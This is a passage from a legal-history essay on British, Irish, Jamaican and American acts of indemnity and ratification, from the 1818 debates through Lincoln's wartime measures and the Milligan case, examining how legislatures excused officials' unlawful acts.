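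In the worst story, officers broke into Robert Swindells's house at night to seize his papers. Romilly, relying on newspaper accounts, said that the shock sent Swindells's wife into premature labour and that she and the baby died. Another child died in the parish workhouse while Swindells was in jail, and the authorities then released him. The Solicitor General said that the bill would not stop Swindells from suing. He may have been right, but the House had refused to establish the facts of any of these cases, and a petitioner would have to risk double costs to find out whether he still had a claim.

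### The amendments that failed

Hansard records six attempts by the opposition in the Commons to write limits into the bill on 13 March 1818. Sir John Newport, a former Chancellor of the Irish Exchequer, wanted the bill to exclude unnecessary cruelty. The law officers assured him that the bill did not cover it, because an act of cruelty was not done for the purpose of arresting or detaining anyone. Another minister added that the Attorney General of 1801, now Lord Chief Justice, had said the same of that year's act.

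Romilly read out the words of the bill, which discharged actions over "any act, matter, or thing", and asked why its drafters would not say "necessary" if they meant it. Henry Brougham imagined counsel citing the old assurance in court and the Chief Justice asking which volume of law reports contained it. Counsel would have to answer that it was in the parliamentary debates, which had no authority there. Brougham also mocked the ministers' claim that an extra word would be superfluous, since the bill already paired near-synonyms in "peace and tranquillity" and "terror and intimidation". Newport withdrew his clause. Brougham moved to insert the words "which may have been necessary" and lost by 149 votes to 39.

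Sir William Burroughs proposed a good-faith clause that would have excluded malicious acts without probable cause from the indemnity. The Attorney General raised a serious objection. He said the bill rested on the presumption that officials had acted honestly and spared them from producing their evidence, but a magistrate accused of malice could clear himself only by producing it. The House rejected the clause. It also rejected Burroughs's proposals to remove the passage about secrecy and to protect only ministers, privy councillors, magistrates and constables. The second of these would have left informers unprotected.

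Newport also proposed that the Treasury pay any damages a jury awarded. He argued that if someone suffered for the public safety, the public should bear the cost. The government already paid damages for ship captains who made an illegal capture while trying to serve the public. The Attorney General answered that a jury could not assess damages without hearing the evidence that the bill was meant to keep secret. Another member thought the proposal was a poor use of public money. The House rejected it.

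Lord Carnarvon devised a clause that better suited the problem ministers described. It would have let a lawsuit go ahead unless the Home Secretary swore, within a month, that nobody could defend it without endangering individuals and harming the public service. This would have protected real secrets while letting other claims proceed. He dropped the clause after the Lords added illegal acts to the bill's purposes, because secrecy was then no longer the bill's only justification. The bill never came close to defeat. The Lords gave it a second reading by 100 votes to 33, and the Commons sent it to committee by 238 to 65.

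### Dicey's defence of indemnity

Dicey called an act of indemnity "the legalisation of illegality" and considered it the highest exercise of Parliament's sovereign power. He nevertheless thought that officials still had reasons to behave. One reason was that they could not be sure of getting an indemnity. Earl Bathurst had made the same point to the Lords in 1818, when he said that ministers used their powers confident that Parliament would protect them if they behaved well, and that fear of a refusal had prevented abuse. His opponents thought this fear imaginary. Sir Robert Heron complained that ministers promised victims a remedy when members opposed the suspension, then produced an indemnity bill when victims complained.

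Dicey's other reason was that the protection an act gave depended on its wording. He regarded the act of 1801 as moderate. He thought it would excuse an irregular arrest, but not spite, extortion or reckless cruelty to a prisoner, and that an official who had executed a political prisoner would still have faced punishment. The law officers gave the same reading in 1818, and Romilly refused to rely on it. The act contained no express exception for cruelty, so Dicey inferred this limit from its stated purpose of arresting and detaining suspects.

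Dicey also had more confidence in Parliament than Romilly did. Lobban explains that Dicey saw Parliament as a partner of the common law and believed public opinion would make Parliament respect liberty as the common law did. On this view, an indemnity was Parliament's considered judgment that the illegal acts had been necessary.

A promised indemnity could protect a jailer from damages later, but it could not keep the prisoner in jail in the meantime. Lobban's *Habeas Corpus, Imperial Rendition, and the Rule of Law* describes an example from 1881, when Irish members were obstructing a bill to allow detention without trial in Ireland. Lord Redesdale suggested that both Houses give the bill a first reading and let the government act on it at once, certain of an indemnity later. The Lord Chancellor, Lord Selborne, refused. He said that every superior judge in the country would be bound to free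 any prisoner who applied, and that the government would be at war with its own courts.

Dicey's confidence depended on a parliament that answered to the people whom officials had harmed. It is doubtful that the Commons did so in 1818, and the legislatures of Ireland in 1798 and Jamaica in 1865 did not.

### Ireland after the rebellion of 1798

Thomas Judkin Fitzgerald, the high sheriff of Tipperary, flogged suspects during the Irish rebellion of 1798 to make them confess. He found a harmless note in French on one of them, a French teacher named Bernard Wright. Fitzgerald could not read the note, took it for treason and had Wright flogged severely. The Irish Parliament, in which no Catholic could sit, had passed an act indemnifying those who suppressed the rebellion, and Fitzgerald relied on it when Wright sued him. In *Wright v Fitzgerald* (1799) the judges told the jury that the act did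 not protect a magistrate who had inflicted such punishment without seriously inquiring into the man's guilt. The jury awarded Wright £500.

The Irish Parliament responded with a second statute in the same year, which made such verdicts much harder to win. In 1818 Lord Holland described its effect to the British Lords, using the case of Francis Doyle, who had also sued Fitzgerald. Lord Avonmore presided, as he had in Wright's case. (Holland dated the trial to the spring of 1798, which must be a slip, since the rebellion had not yet begun.) Avonmore told the jury that without the indemnity acts no damages would be too great. But to find for Doyle, they now had to conclude that Fitzgerald had acted maliciously and "not with an intent of suppressing the rebellion". Avonmore said the act put an "insuperable bar between injury and redress", and Fitzgerald won.

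The same judge thus reached opposite results for the same defendant under two differently worded acts. In Wright's case Fitzgerald had to show that he had behaved like a responsible magistrate, while in Doyle's case the victim had to prove Fitzgerald's state of mind. The second test protects a man who flogs suspects because he sincerely wants to crush a rebellion, however cruel or mistaken he is.

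Newport told the Commons about a third victim, whom he knew through his own brother. Fitzgerald had arrested Matthew Scott, a prosperous corn merchant, on the word of an informer whom Avonmore later called a perjured villain. Scott's friends offered bail of £100,000, which Fitzgerald refused. After five or six days Fitzgerald offered to release Scott on bail of £20,000, but Scott demanded a trial to clear his name and never got one. The price of corn fell while he was in jail and unable to attend to his business, and he went bankrupt. The indemnity blocked his lawsuit, and the government made Fitzgerald a baronet.

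Newport believed that these acts had so disgraced the Irish Parliament that few people regretted its abolition soon afterwards. He was a partisan witness, and union with Britain had other causes. But according to Holland, Avonmore gave the same reason for voting to abolish a parliament in which he had made his career.

### Jamaica and *Phillips v Eyre*

In October 1865 black Jamaicans rebelled at Morant Bay. Governor Edward Eyre proclaimed martial law and kept it in force for a month, although the unrest had ended within days. According to Lobban, the forces killed 439 people, either by shooting them or by executing them after military trials. One of the dead was George Gordon, a member of the island's assembly and a critic of Eyre. He had been in Kingston, where martial law did not apply, and Eyre's officers moved him to Morant Bay so a military court could try him.

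The lawyer W. F. Finlason defended Eyre with an argument close to Camden's. He said the Crown had an inherent power to proclaim martial law, so officers who acted under it had done nothing illegal and needed no indemnity. The liberals who tried to prosecute Eyre held that soldiers could use only necessary force, and that a jury should settle any dispute over what was necessary. In their view, an execution by a military court was technically murder unless a legislature forgave it. Chief Justice Cockburn supported them in his address to a grand jury, but every prosecution failed.

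Jamaica's legislature had already passed an indemnity act. It covered Eyre and everyone who had acted to end the rebellion, either under his authority or in good faith during martial law, and it declared their actions lawful. Dicey thought the British act of 1801 was moderate and cited the Jamaican act as its opposite.

Alexander Phillips, whom Eyre's forces had imprisoned and flogged, sued Eyre in England for assault and false imprisonment. In *Phillips v Eyre* (1870) his lawyers argued that the Jamaican act was contrary to natural justice because it took away his existing right to sue and because Eyre himself, as governor, had assented to it. Mr Justice Willes accepted that retrospective laws were "of questionable policy". Law should normally guide future conduct and should not change the character of what people did in reliance on the old rules, so a court would not read a statute as retrospective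 unless its meaning was clear. But he did not think every such law unjust. After a rebellion, a legislature might reasonably decide that those who had suppressed it should not spend years defending lawsuits, and that decision was the legislature's to make. Eyre's assent did not invalidate the act, because he had given it as the Crown's representative.

A Jamaican statute could not directly bind an English court, so Willes relied on the rule that someone suing in England over a wrong committed abroad had to show both that the act would have been wrongful in England and that the law of the place did not justify it. The indemnity had retroactively made Eyre's conduct lawful in Jamaica, so Phillips had no claim. The case became the leading authority that British courts would enforce a clear retrospective indemnity. Willes's reasoning is orthodox, but he treated the Jamaican legislature as a neutral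 judge of the emergency, when it represented very few of the people whom Eyre's forces had killed and flogged.

*Responsible government in the Dominions* notes that Eyre's indemnity barred only civil claims in England. A governor could still be tried there for murder under British statutes, which a colonial act could not override. Eyre was not convicted, but a committee of supporters had to pay his heavy legal costs. New Zealand's government protested in 1869 that this liability to prosecution left governors who followed their ministers' advice in an impossible position.

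Later colonial governments learned to secure indemnity before ending martial law. Natal's government would not end martial law until its indemnity act had received the royal assent, because the courts could have acted as soon as it ended. Officials who fear lawsuits thus have a reason to prolong an emergency until they are indemnified, a drawback that the debaters of 1818 had not considered.

### Paying the victims: 1920 and 1965

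The Indemnity Act 1920, which dealt with the First World War, came closest to what Newport had wanted. It barred most legal proceedings over wartime acts by servants of the Crown or people acting under their authority. The bar covered only acts done in good faith and in the course of duty, for the defence of the realm or otherwise in the public interest. A court would presume good faith unless the claimant disproved it. In return, people whose ships the government had requisitioned, or whose property or business it had interfered with, could claim compensation from a tribunal for their direct losses.

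The government had reason to offer compensation. Earlier that year, in *Attorney-General v De Keyser's Royal Hotel*, the House of Lords had held that the government could not avoid paying the compensation a statute required by taking over a London hotel under the royal prerogative instead. The 1920 scheme paid for damage to property and trade, but an innocent person whom officials had wrongly locked up had no similar entitlement if they had lost only their liberty.

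The War Damage Act 1965 abolished the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys in war. In 1942 British forces had destroyed the Burmah Oil Company's installations near Rangoon to keep the advancing Japanese army from using them. In *Burmah Oil Co v Lord Advocate* (1964) the House of Lords held, by three to two, that the destruction was lawful but that the Crown had to pay for it. Parliament responded with the 1965 Act, which applied to past as well as future damage and required the courts to dismiss claims already before them.

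Strictly, this was not an indemnity, since nobody had broken the law and no official needed protection. It belongs with the others because Parliament used the same power, this time to benefit the Treasury. The judges had in effect adopted Newport's principle that the public should pay for its own safety, and Parliament rejected it for a second time.

### How the drafting differed

| Act | Period or events | Who was protected | Good faith and burden of proof | Compensation |
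|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain embargo, 1766 | One order in council | Ministers who advised it and officers who enforced it | No test; Parliament declared the order necessary | None |
| Ireland, second act, 1799 | The rebellion of 1798 | Those who suppressed it | Victim had to prove malice and the lack of any intent to suppress the rebellion | None |
| Great Britain, 1801 | About eight years | Anyone who detained treason suspects, or ordered or advised it | No express test | None; double costs for those who sued |
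| Great Britain, 1818 | From 26 January 1817 | Anyone involved, including informers | No express test; Commons rejected one | None; double costs for those who sued |
| Jamaica, 1865 | The Morant Bay rebellion | The governor, those under his authority and others acting in good faith | Good faith or the governor's authority was enough | None |
| United Kingdom, 1920 | First World War | Servants of the Crown and those acting under them | Good faith required, but presumed | For property and business losses |
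| War Damage Act 1965 | Past and future wars | The Crown | Not relevant, since the acts were lawful | Abolished at common law |

Who had to prove good or bad faith mattered at least as much as whether an act had a good-faith clause. The 1920 act had such a clause, but it left claimants to prove bad faith, which would have been hard without access to official papers. Parliament also gave the broadest protection when it knew least about what officials had done. It could describe the embargo of 1766 exactly and forgave only that, but in 1818 it forgave whole classes of acts after refusing to examine the complaints.

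No legislature in these cases turned down a government that asked for an indemnity. That is weak evidence that refusal was impossible, because a minister who expected to lose would not have asked. According to Lansdowne, Sir Robert Walpole chose not to seek an indemnity after the suspension of 1722. Legislatures sometimes set limits at the outset. The first act of 1746 had a closing date, for example, but Parliament extended it within months. In 1818 the Commons defeated five of the six attempts to amend the bill, and Newport withdrew the other. Wright's is the one clear case in which a victim won despite an indemnity. He won because of a judge and jury, and the Irish Parliament changed the law within the year.

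## What happened when American officials, from Captain Little to Lincoln, asked Congress to excuse them?

Before the Civil War, American officers who had broken the law usually asked Congress for money, and Congress often paid. In 1861 Abraham Lincoln needed more than money, because he had enlarged the army, blockaded the South and allowed soldiers to jail civilians without Congress's approval. Congress soon validated what he had done to raise troops. It left the legality of the blockade and the arrests in doubt, and waited until 1863 to protect the officers who had made the arrests.

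### Courts judged and Congress paid

In the early republic, people could not sue the United States without its consent, but they could sue the officer who had harmed them. The legal scholar Andrew Kent describes these suits as a crucial way around the government's immunity. The plaintiff alleged an ordinary private wrong, such as trespass, and the officer had to name a law that justified it. An officer who could not owed the damages personally.

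Captain George Little had presidential orders, but they did not help him. In February 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorised the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. The instructions to naval commanders enclosed the act and pointed out the relevant section, but they also told commanders to catch American ships sailing "to or from" French ports, including ships that used Danish papers as cover. That December, Little's frigate and another captured the *Flying Fish* near Hispaniola. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the brig had delivered dry goods to the French port of Jérémie and was carrying coffee home, so the statute did not apply to its voyage. The brig was not American either, since its owner was a Prussian living on the Danish island of St Thomas. Little's suspicion that it was American was reasonable,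 because its master had worked on American ships for years and spoke like an American.

A district court gave the ship back but refused damages. On appeal the circuit court awarded $8,504, and Little took the case to the Supreme Court. Chief Justice John Marshall admitted that he had first wanted to excuse Little. In the text on FindLaw, he explains that he had thought of treating military officers differently from civil ones, because soldiers are expected to obey. He had also thought that the owner should seek redress by negotiating with the government that gave the order. His colleagues changed his mind. He concluded that the President's instructions could not "legalize an act which, without those instructions, would have been a plain trespass", as reprinted in the University of Chicago Press's *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 11*.

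Little then turned to Congress. A one-paragraph statute of January 1807, printed in the *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*, directed Treasury officials to settle his "damages, interest and charges". It did not approve the capture or criticise the Court. The relief came nearly three years after Little lost his case and seven years after the capture. In the same session, Congress repaid the customs collector of New York for damages he had paid for wrongly seizing two ships.

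The Supreme Court described this division of labour in *The Apollon* (1824). A customs collector had seized a French ship on a boundary river as it headed for Spanish territory. The dispute concerned a tonnage duty, and the statute did not authorise forfeiture of a ship for nonpayment. Justice Joseph Story nevertheless used the case to discuss emergencies. In the passage that vLex reproduces, he accepted that the executive might have to prevent "an irreparable mischief" by measures that no law authorised. If the executive took that responsibility in justifiable circumstances, he wrote, the legislature would "doubtless apply a proper indemnity". But the Court could decide only whether someone had broken the law and, if so, what the injured party was owed.

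Story's remark is close to Jefferson's doctrine, but neither Story's case nor Little's fits that doctrine well. Seizing the French ship wasn't necessary to save the country, and Little thought he was obeying the law. The two cases are better evidence of how Congress treated honest mistakes than of how it treated deliberate lawbreaking.

A wartime officer could have a stronger claim of necessity. In February 1847, during the Mexican War, Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell took a trader's wagons, mules and goods at Chihuahua for use by an American expedition. The trader, Manuel Harmony, sued him for trespass in New York, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a large verdict against Mitchell in *Mitchell v. Harmony*. Chief Justice Roger Taney accepted that an officer could take private property in an immediate and pressing emergency, and that a jury should judge the emergency by what the officer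 knew at the time. But the jury had found no such emergency, and the Court held that his commander's order did not excuse Mitchell.

The fullest study of how often Congress reimbursed officers is *Public Wrongs and Private Bills* (Pfander and Hunt 2010). It identifies cases in which officers petitioned Congress for reimbursement and examines how court judgments and private bills together affected officers' incentives to obey the law. Pfander and Hunt conclude that indemnification was relatively routine, and that Congress took responsibility for deciding which officers deserved it. In their account, this made sovereign immunity much less harsh than it sounds, because the victim won damages from the officer and the public ultimately bore the loss.

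This is good evidence that an officer who had acted honestly in the line of duty could expect help, but weaker evidence about officers in general, because those who expected a refusal may never have petitioned. Routine relief could also be slow. Private claims took up so much of Congress's time that by 1832 it was setting aside two days a week for them. An officer without Little's patience or credit might have been ruined while he waited.

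The American practice treated victims far better than the British acts of 1801 and 1818, which barred lawsuits. Samuel Goodman, the owner of the *Flying Fish*, kept his judgment, and Congress did not have to decide whether he deserved it. Congress also judged a specific case, in which a court had already established the facts and the amount at stake.

### Andrew Jackson's fine

Jackson's request was harder to treat as an ordinary claim. In December 1814, with a British army approaching New Orleans, he put the city under martial law. He defeated the British on January 8, 1815, but kept martial law for two more months while he waited for official news of peace. In March he arrested Louis Louaillier, a state legislator who had criticised him in a newspaper. When the federal judge Dominick Hall issued a writ of habeas corpus for Louaillier, Jackson arrested the judge too and sent him out of the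 city.

After the news of peace arrived, Hall returned to his court and fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt, which Jackson paid. His submission became part of his legend, and it was real, since he commanded the troops and had the crowd on his side. But he obeyed the judge only after the danger was over, and the arrests were much harder to defend than his measures before the battle.

Congress repaid Jackson's fine in February 1844 with six per cent interest, for a total of about $2,700. By then Jackson was an ailing former President, and his supporters wanted vindication more than money. His Whig opponents had tried to add a statement that the refund implied no criticism of Hall, but Jackson's supporters would not accept it. The final act did not settle whether Jackson or Hall had been right.

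Lincoln later used the refund to defend military arrests of civilians. In May 1863 a group of New York Democrats led by Erastus Corning protested to him against such arrests. In his published reply that June, he told the story of Jackson, Louaillier and Hall and described the refund as Congress's "subsequent approval" of Jackson's conduct, although the act, passed nineteen years earlier, had only repaid the fine. Jefferson had hoped that asking forgiveness for a particular action would mark the limits of executive power more clearly. Jackson's case suggests that forgiveness can blur those limits if the legislature does not state what it is forgiving.

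### What had Lincoln done before Congress met?

Confederate forces bombarded Fort Sumter in Charleston Harbor on April 12, 1861, and the garrison surrendered the next day. On April 15 Lincoln called out the militia and summoned Congress to a special session beginning July 4, more than eleven weeks later. His first measures during those weeks had very different legal foundations.

| Measure | Authority at the time | What Lincoln told Congress on July 4 | What Congress did by August 6 |
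|---|---|---|---|
| Call for 75,000 militia, April 15 | A 1795 statute on suppressing insurrection | It was strictly legal | Validated it |
| Blockade of Southern ports, April 19 and 27 | No specific statute; a disputed claim to war powers | It was strictly legal | Gave him power to close ports in future; did not name the blockade |
| Suspension of habeas corpus, from April 27 | The Constitution allows suspension in a rebellion but does not say by whom | It was lawful, and any legislation was for Congress to decide | Did not name it |
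| More volunteers, soldiers and sailors, May 3 | None; the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise forces | He trusted Congress to ratify it | Validated it |
| Advance of $2 million to private citizens, April | None | Nothing | Did not name it |

Lincoln's clearest breach was enlarging the armed forces. He called for 42,034 volunteers to serve for up to three years, and added 22,714 men to the regular army and 18,000 to the navy. The 1795 statute let him call into federal service the militia, a part-time force that the states maintained, but it did not let him create new regiments of the national army.

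Lincoln had also directed the Treasury to advance public money to three private citizens in New York to buy military supplies. He thought the departments had too many disloyal officials to trust the usual channels, and rioters in Baltimore had just cut Washington's rail link with the North. His message of July 4 did not mention the advance. He explained it to Congress in May 1862, after the House had censured his former Secretary of War, Simon Cameron, for giving another private agent control of large sums. Lincoln wrote that he and the whole cabinet shared the responsibility. He admitted that some of the measures they had taken in the crisis were "without any authority of law", and said he knew of no money lost as a result.

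That was Lincoln's most candid admission to Congress, and he made it more than a year after the event. Under the early American doctrine, officials were expected to disclose their actions immediately, but Lincoln explained his own part only after the House had condemned a subordinate for similar conduct.

The suspension of habeas corpus did the most direct harm to individuals. Lincoln authorised his commanding general, Winfield Scott, to suspend the writ along the military line between Philadelphia and Washington. Soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer, at home at night and held him at Fort McHenry. Chief Justice Taney ordered the commander to produce him, and the commander refused. Taney then held in *Ex parte Merryman* that only Congress could suspend the writ, and sent the opinion to Lincoln. Lincoln nevertheless extended the suspension to New York on July 2, two days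 before Congress met.

### What did Lincoln ask Congress to ratify?

In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln asked forgiveness for much less than he had done, though readers often take the message as a general confession. He described both the militia call and the blockade as "strictly legal". He used the phrase "whether strictly legal or not" only for the volunteers and the larger army and navy. He wrote that he had ventured on these measures because of popular demand and public necessity, and that he trusted Congress would "readily ratify them".

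He added that he believed he had done nothing beyond the "constitutional competency of Congress". This was a weaker claim than saying he had acted lawfully. It meant Congress could have authorised the measures beforehand, and so could reasonably adopt them afterwards. It also distinguished his case from the Louisiana Purchase, which Jefferson believed Congress had no power to authorise either.

In defending his suspension of habeas corpus, Lincoln asked whether all the laws but one should go unexecuted, and the government itself collapse, "lest that one be violated". He suggested that he might break his oath by letting the government fall when disregarding a single law would save it. He immediately added that the question did not arise, because he did not believe he had violated any law, though people quote the passage as his case for doing so. He argued that the Constitution permitted suspension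 in a rebellion when public safety required it, but did not specify who should decide. Its framers, he reasoned, could not have meant the country to wait for Congress when rebels might prevent Congress from meeting.

So Lincoln gave an argument for breaking the law and then denied that he needed the argument. He also did not ask Congress to ratify the suspension of habeas corpus. He promised a fuller legal opinion from his Attorney General and left it to the "better judgment of Congress" whether to legislate at all, which meant he could go on claiming the power if Congress did nothing.

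The message also told members very little about the arrests. Lincoln said that his generals had used the authority "very sparingly", but he did not name any prisoners or say why any of them were held. Senator Anthony Kennedy of Maryland complained that he still did not know why the army had suspended the writ in any particular case in his state. Members could judge the size of an army from the proclamations before them, but they had no comparable way to judge whether an arrest had been necessary.

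### The resolution that failed

Lincoln had asked Congress to ratify only the enlargement of the forces, but the joint resolution that the Senate took up on July 10 covered six measures. The American Annual Cyclopaedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861* prints the text. The resolution listed the militia call, the two blockade proclamations, the suspension of the writ between Philadelphia and Washington, the enlargement of the forces, and a proclamation of May 10 that allowed the commander on the Florida coast to suspend the writ. It declared all of them "in all respects legal and valid", as though Congress had authorised them in advance. It omitted the order of July 2 and the advance of $2 million.

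The resolution's supporters expected it to pass quickly. Henry Wilson of Massachusetts said that the emergency had forced Lincoln to act and that his actions had saved the capital. Edward Baker of Oregon, a friend of Lincoln's, offered "to ratify whatever needs ratification". Lincoln had asked for 400,000 men and $400 million, and Baker proposed to give him 500,000 men and $500 million. Senators who disliked standing armies secured a proviso that nothing in the resolution authorised a permanent increase in the army or navy.

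John Breckinridge of Kentucky made the most searching constitutional objection. He argued that if a bare majority could validate an unconstitutional act by resolution, Congress could change the Constitution without the amendment process, and could also give the President forbidden powers in advance. He also denied that the President's actions had been necessary. He said Congress had refused in its previous session to pass a bill giving the President more force, and asked what had changed since.

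Fort Sumter had since fallen, which is a strong answer on the facts. Breckinridge's constitutional argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies only to measures that the Constitution forbids or reserves to someone other than Congress. Congress had the power to raise an army, so it could approve the new regiments without a constitutional amendment. Breckinridge failed to distinguish between a President who had used Congress's power without permission and one who had used a power that nobody had.

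Other senators wanted to approve only some of the acts on the list. Milton Latham of California would excuse a technical breach if "imperious necessity" had required it. He therefore approved the militia call, the blockade and the suspension of habeas corpus in Florida, and said he would have voted to impeach Lincoln if he had failed to act. He rejected the Maryland suspension, since the state's voters had just returned loyal representatives and nobody had shown that its judges were disloyal. He also thought that volunteers could have done the work of the extra regular troops. Wilson had answered Kennedy on Maryland by pointing to the mob that had killed Union soldiers in Baltimore, but the riot did not show that the courts were unable to try the rioters.

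The resolution lost support in Lincoln's own party. On August 2 Lyman Trumbull of Illinois asked whether a declaration by Congress would make the acts legal if they were "unconstitutional and void". He was willing to excuse the administration, but he wanted the Senate to finish a bill granting it future powers before approving the powers it had already used. Lot Morrill of Maine objected because he believed that everything Lincoln had done was constitutional, and he complained that by offering to ratify it the Senate had seemed to concede that it was not.

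John Sherman of Ohio, who explained his position most clearly, thought the militia call and the blockade were legal, but that only Congress could enlarge the regular army or suspend habeas corpus. He said Lincoln "did precisely what I would have done", but that he would vote against the resolution because a senator under oath could not declare those acts legal when they were not.

Sherman's difficulty came from how the resolution was drafted. An indemnity that protected Lincoln and his officers without calling their acts legal would have let him vote as he felt. The British Parliament had used such wording for the grain embargo in 1766. The American resolution instead put six different measures to a single vote and declared all of them lawful.

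Trusten Polk of Missouri noticed that the same senators who had refused him one day's delay in July now wanted to postpone the question. The Senate still took up the resolution that day, by 28 votes to 11, and refused by 23 to 17 to send it to a committee, but it did not vote on passage. On August 6, the last day of the session, the Senate laid the resolution aside and turned to executive business.

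### A clause in the soldiers' pay act

On the same day, Congress passed an act to raise the pay of private soldiers to $13 a month. Section 3, as printed in the *Public Acts of the Thirty-Seventh Congress of the United States*, approved and "legalized" all of the President's acts, proclamations and orders since March 4 "respecting the army and navy", or relating to the militia and volunteers. It kept the resolution's formula, giving them the same effect as if Congress had authorised them beforehand.

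This clause certainly covered the enlargement of the forces, which was what Lincoln had asked for, but it omitted the failed resolution's list of measures and mentioned neither habeas corpus nor the blockade. The Annual Cyclopaedia therefore overstated its effect in reporting that it secured the resolution's object. A supporter could argue that the clause covered both habeas corpus and the blockade, because the navy enforced the blockade and Lincoln had addressed his suspension order to a general. The marginal note in the printed statutes supports that reading, since it refers to all five of Lincoln's proclamations from the militia call to the Florida suspension, but an editor's note is not part of an act. Senators had also spent weeks arguing over habeas corpus by name, and it would be strange if they had settled that argument with a phrase about the army and navy.

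The omission helped the clause to pass, because senators could vote for it without endorsing the Maryland arrests or conceding that they were illegal. But it made things harder for anyone who later needed to know what Congress had approved, starting with the owners of ships that the navy had captured.

Congress also approved some of Lincoln's measures by paying for them. On July 13 it appropriated $5.76 million to pay the militia and volunteers for their service up to the end of June. Another act passed that day allowed the President to close Southern ports and to declare a state's inhabitants in insurrection. Trade with them would then be unlawful, and ships that broke the rules would be forfeit. The second act gave him a firm statutory basis for measures against Southern trade from then on, but it did not expressly cover those he had taken since April.

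### Could Congress make the blockade lawful afterwards?

In the *Prize Cases* of March 1863, the Supreme Court had to decide whether the navy had lawfully captured four ships between May and July 10, 1861, before the July act passed. One ship was British, another was Mexican, and the owners of the other two lived in Richmond. If Lincoln had lacked the power to impose a blockade, the owners were entitled to get their property back. The Court ruled against them on the main question by five votes to four. All three justices Lincoln had appointed were in the majority.

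Justice Robert Grier based the decision mainly on the President's own powers. He reasoned that a civil war exists in fact before anyone declares it, and that the President had to meet it "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name", which required no ratification. Grier added that if Lincoln had needed the consent of Congress, the act of August 1861 had supplied it, because under an old rule of agency law a later ratification counts as a prior command. He wrote that the ratification had "operated to perfectly cure the defect".

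When Grier quoted the ratifying clause, he replaced the words that limited it to the army, the navy and the militia with "&c." His argument holds only if those words cover a blockade, but he did not explain why they would. He acknowledged that a retrospective law might raise problems in a criminal trial, but thought that objection had no force in a dispute over captured property under the law of nations.

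Justice Samuel Nelson, writing for the four dissenters, including Taney, accepted that the country was in a terrible conflict but argued that only Congress could make it a war in the legal sense, and that Congress had not done so until July 13. Without a legal war, he reasoned, the government had no right to confiscate the ships of people who had done nothing wrong. The earlier captures therefore had no constitutional authority, and "no subsequent ratification could make them valid". Nelson compared the government's argument to an *ex post facto* law, which punishes people for something that was innocent when they did it. A shipowner who set out in May could not have known that Congress would approve the blockade in August.

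Grier did not need the ratification argument, because he had already held that Lincoln could act without Congress's approval. But the argument gave ratification far more power than it had in Captain Little's case. In 1804 the owner won because a President's order could not extend a statute, and Congress later paid the captain's debt. Under Grier's argument, Congress could instead have retroactively approved the capture of the *Flying Fish*, and Goodman would have lost his ship.

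Nelson's objection is strongest for neutral owners, who bore a loss so that the government could fix its own lack of authority. Congress could have approved the blockade and still paid them for captures made before its approval. Nobody proposed this in the resolution or the pay act, although Congress knew the idea well from private bills to pay for officials' mistakes.

### The Habeas Corpus Act of 1863

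The arrests continued, and in September 1862 Lincoln suspended habeas corpus throughout the country for several classes of prisoner, including people who discouraged men from enlisting. The army held thousands of civilians during the war, and some sued. *The Indemnity Act of 1863*, a study in the *Michigan Law Review*, treats a law to protect the officers as the "inevitable sequel" to holding civilians under military authority.

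Congress passed that law on March 3, 1863, a week before the decision in the *Prize Cases*. Its first section declared that the President "is authorized" to suspend the writ during the rebellion. Members could read this as a new grant of power or as recognition of a power he already had, so those who agreed with Taney and those who agreed with Lincoln could both support it. The law still left open whether the President could suspend the writ without Congress, the question Congress had avoided in 1861.

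The act made any order of the President, or under his authority, a defence to civil or criminal proceedings over a search, seizure, arrest or imprisonment. It let defendants move cases from state courts, where juries might be hostile, to federal ones. Claimants had two years to sue, and those who lost could owe double costs, as under the British acts of 1801 and 1818. The act contained no good-faith clause and provided no compensation for people arrested by mistake.

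The protection also covered orders given later in the rebellion. For arrests under those orders, the act therefore worked as advance authorization, and an officer with a presidential order no longer had to wonder whether Congress would forgive him.

In return, Congress required the government to give federal judges lists of its civilian prisoners in states where the courts were working. If a grand jury finished its session without indicting a listed prisoner, the judge was to order that person's release, on condition of an oath of allegiance. This was a better safeguard than anything in the British acts, because it applied while the prisoner was still in jail. But it relied on officials to supply the lists, and they often left people off them.

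Some state judges refused to accept the indemnity. Indiana's highest court held in *Griffin v. Wilcox* (1863) that Congress could not take away a citizen's remedy for an illegal arrest. The U.S. Supreme Court, however, enforced the time limit in *Mitchell v. Clark* (1884). During the war a Union general had ordered tenants in St. Louis to pay their rent to the army instead of to their landlord, whom he considered disloyal. The landlord later sued them for the same rent, and the Court held that he was too late. Justice Samuel Miller wrote that Congress could protect people afterwards for anything it could have authorised beforehand, and that all governments passed such acts when they had to.

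Justice Stephen Field dissented. Missouri was a loyal state with working courts, and he thought no general could confiscate a private debt there by giving an order. He did not believe Congress could have authorised the order either, so Miller's rule did not settle the case for him. Breckinridge and the supporters of the 1861 resolution had disagreed over the same question, but here the answer decided who bore the loss of the rent the general had taken, and it fell on the landlord.

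### Lambdin Milligan's five dollars

Milligan's case shows how the 1863 act could affect a claimant even after the Supreme Court had upheld his rights. Soldiers arrested him at home in Indiana in October 1864, and a military commission sentenced him to hang for conspiring against the government. A grand jury met in January 1865 and did not indict him, so under the act he should have gone free. The army held him until the Supreme Court ruled in April 1866 that the commission had no power to try him.

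Congress disliked the Court's reasoning. In March 1867, less than three months after the justices published their opinions, it passed another act approving the President's wartime proclamations and orders on martial law, military trials and arrests. Congress used much the same wording as in 1861 and tried to keep civil courts from reviewing what officers had done under those orders.

Milligan nevertheless sued General Alvin Hovey, who had ordered his arrest, along with members of the commission and others. The case went to trial in federal court in 1871, and Benjamin Harrison, a future President, defended the officers. The jury found for Milligan and awarded him five dollars. Because he had filed his suit in March 1868, the two-year limit allowed him to claim for only the last few weeks of his roughly eighteen months in prison.

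An Indiana jury soon after the war may not have wanted to award Milligan much anyway. But the time limit excluded most of his imprisonment from the damages, even though he could hardly have been expected to sue his jailers while under sentence of death. In Captain Little's day, a court measured the whole loss and left Congress to decide who should pay it, but by 1871 Congress had already limited how much of the loss a court could consider.

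### Did Lincoln really submit to Congress?

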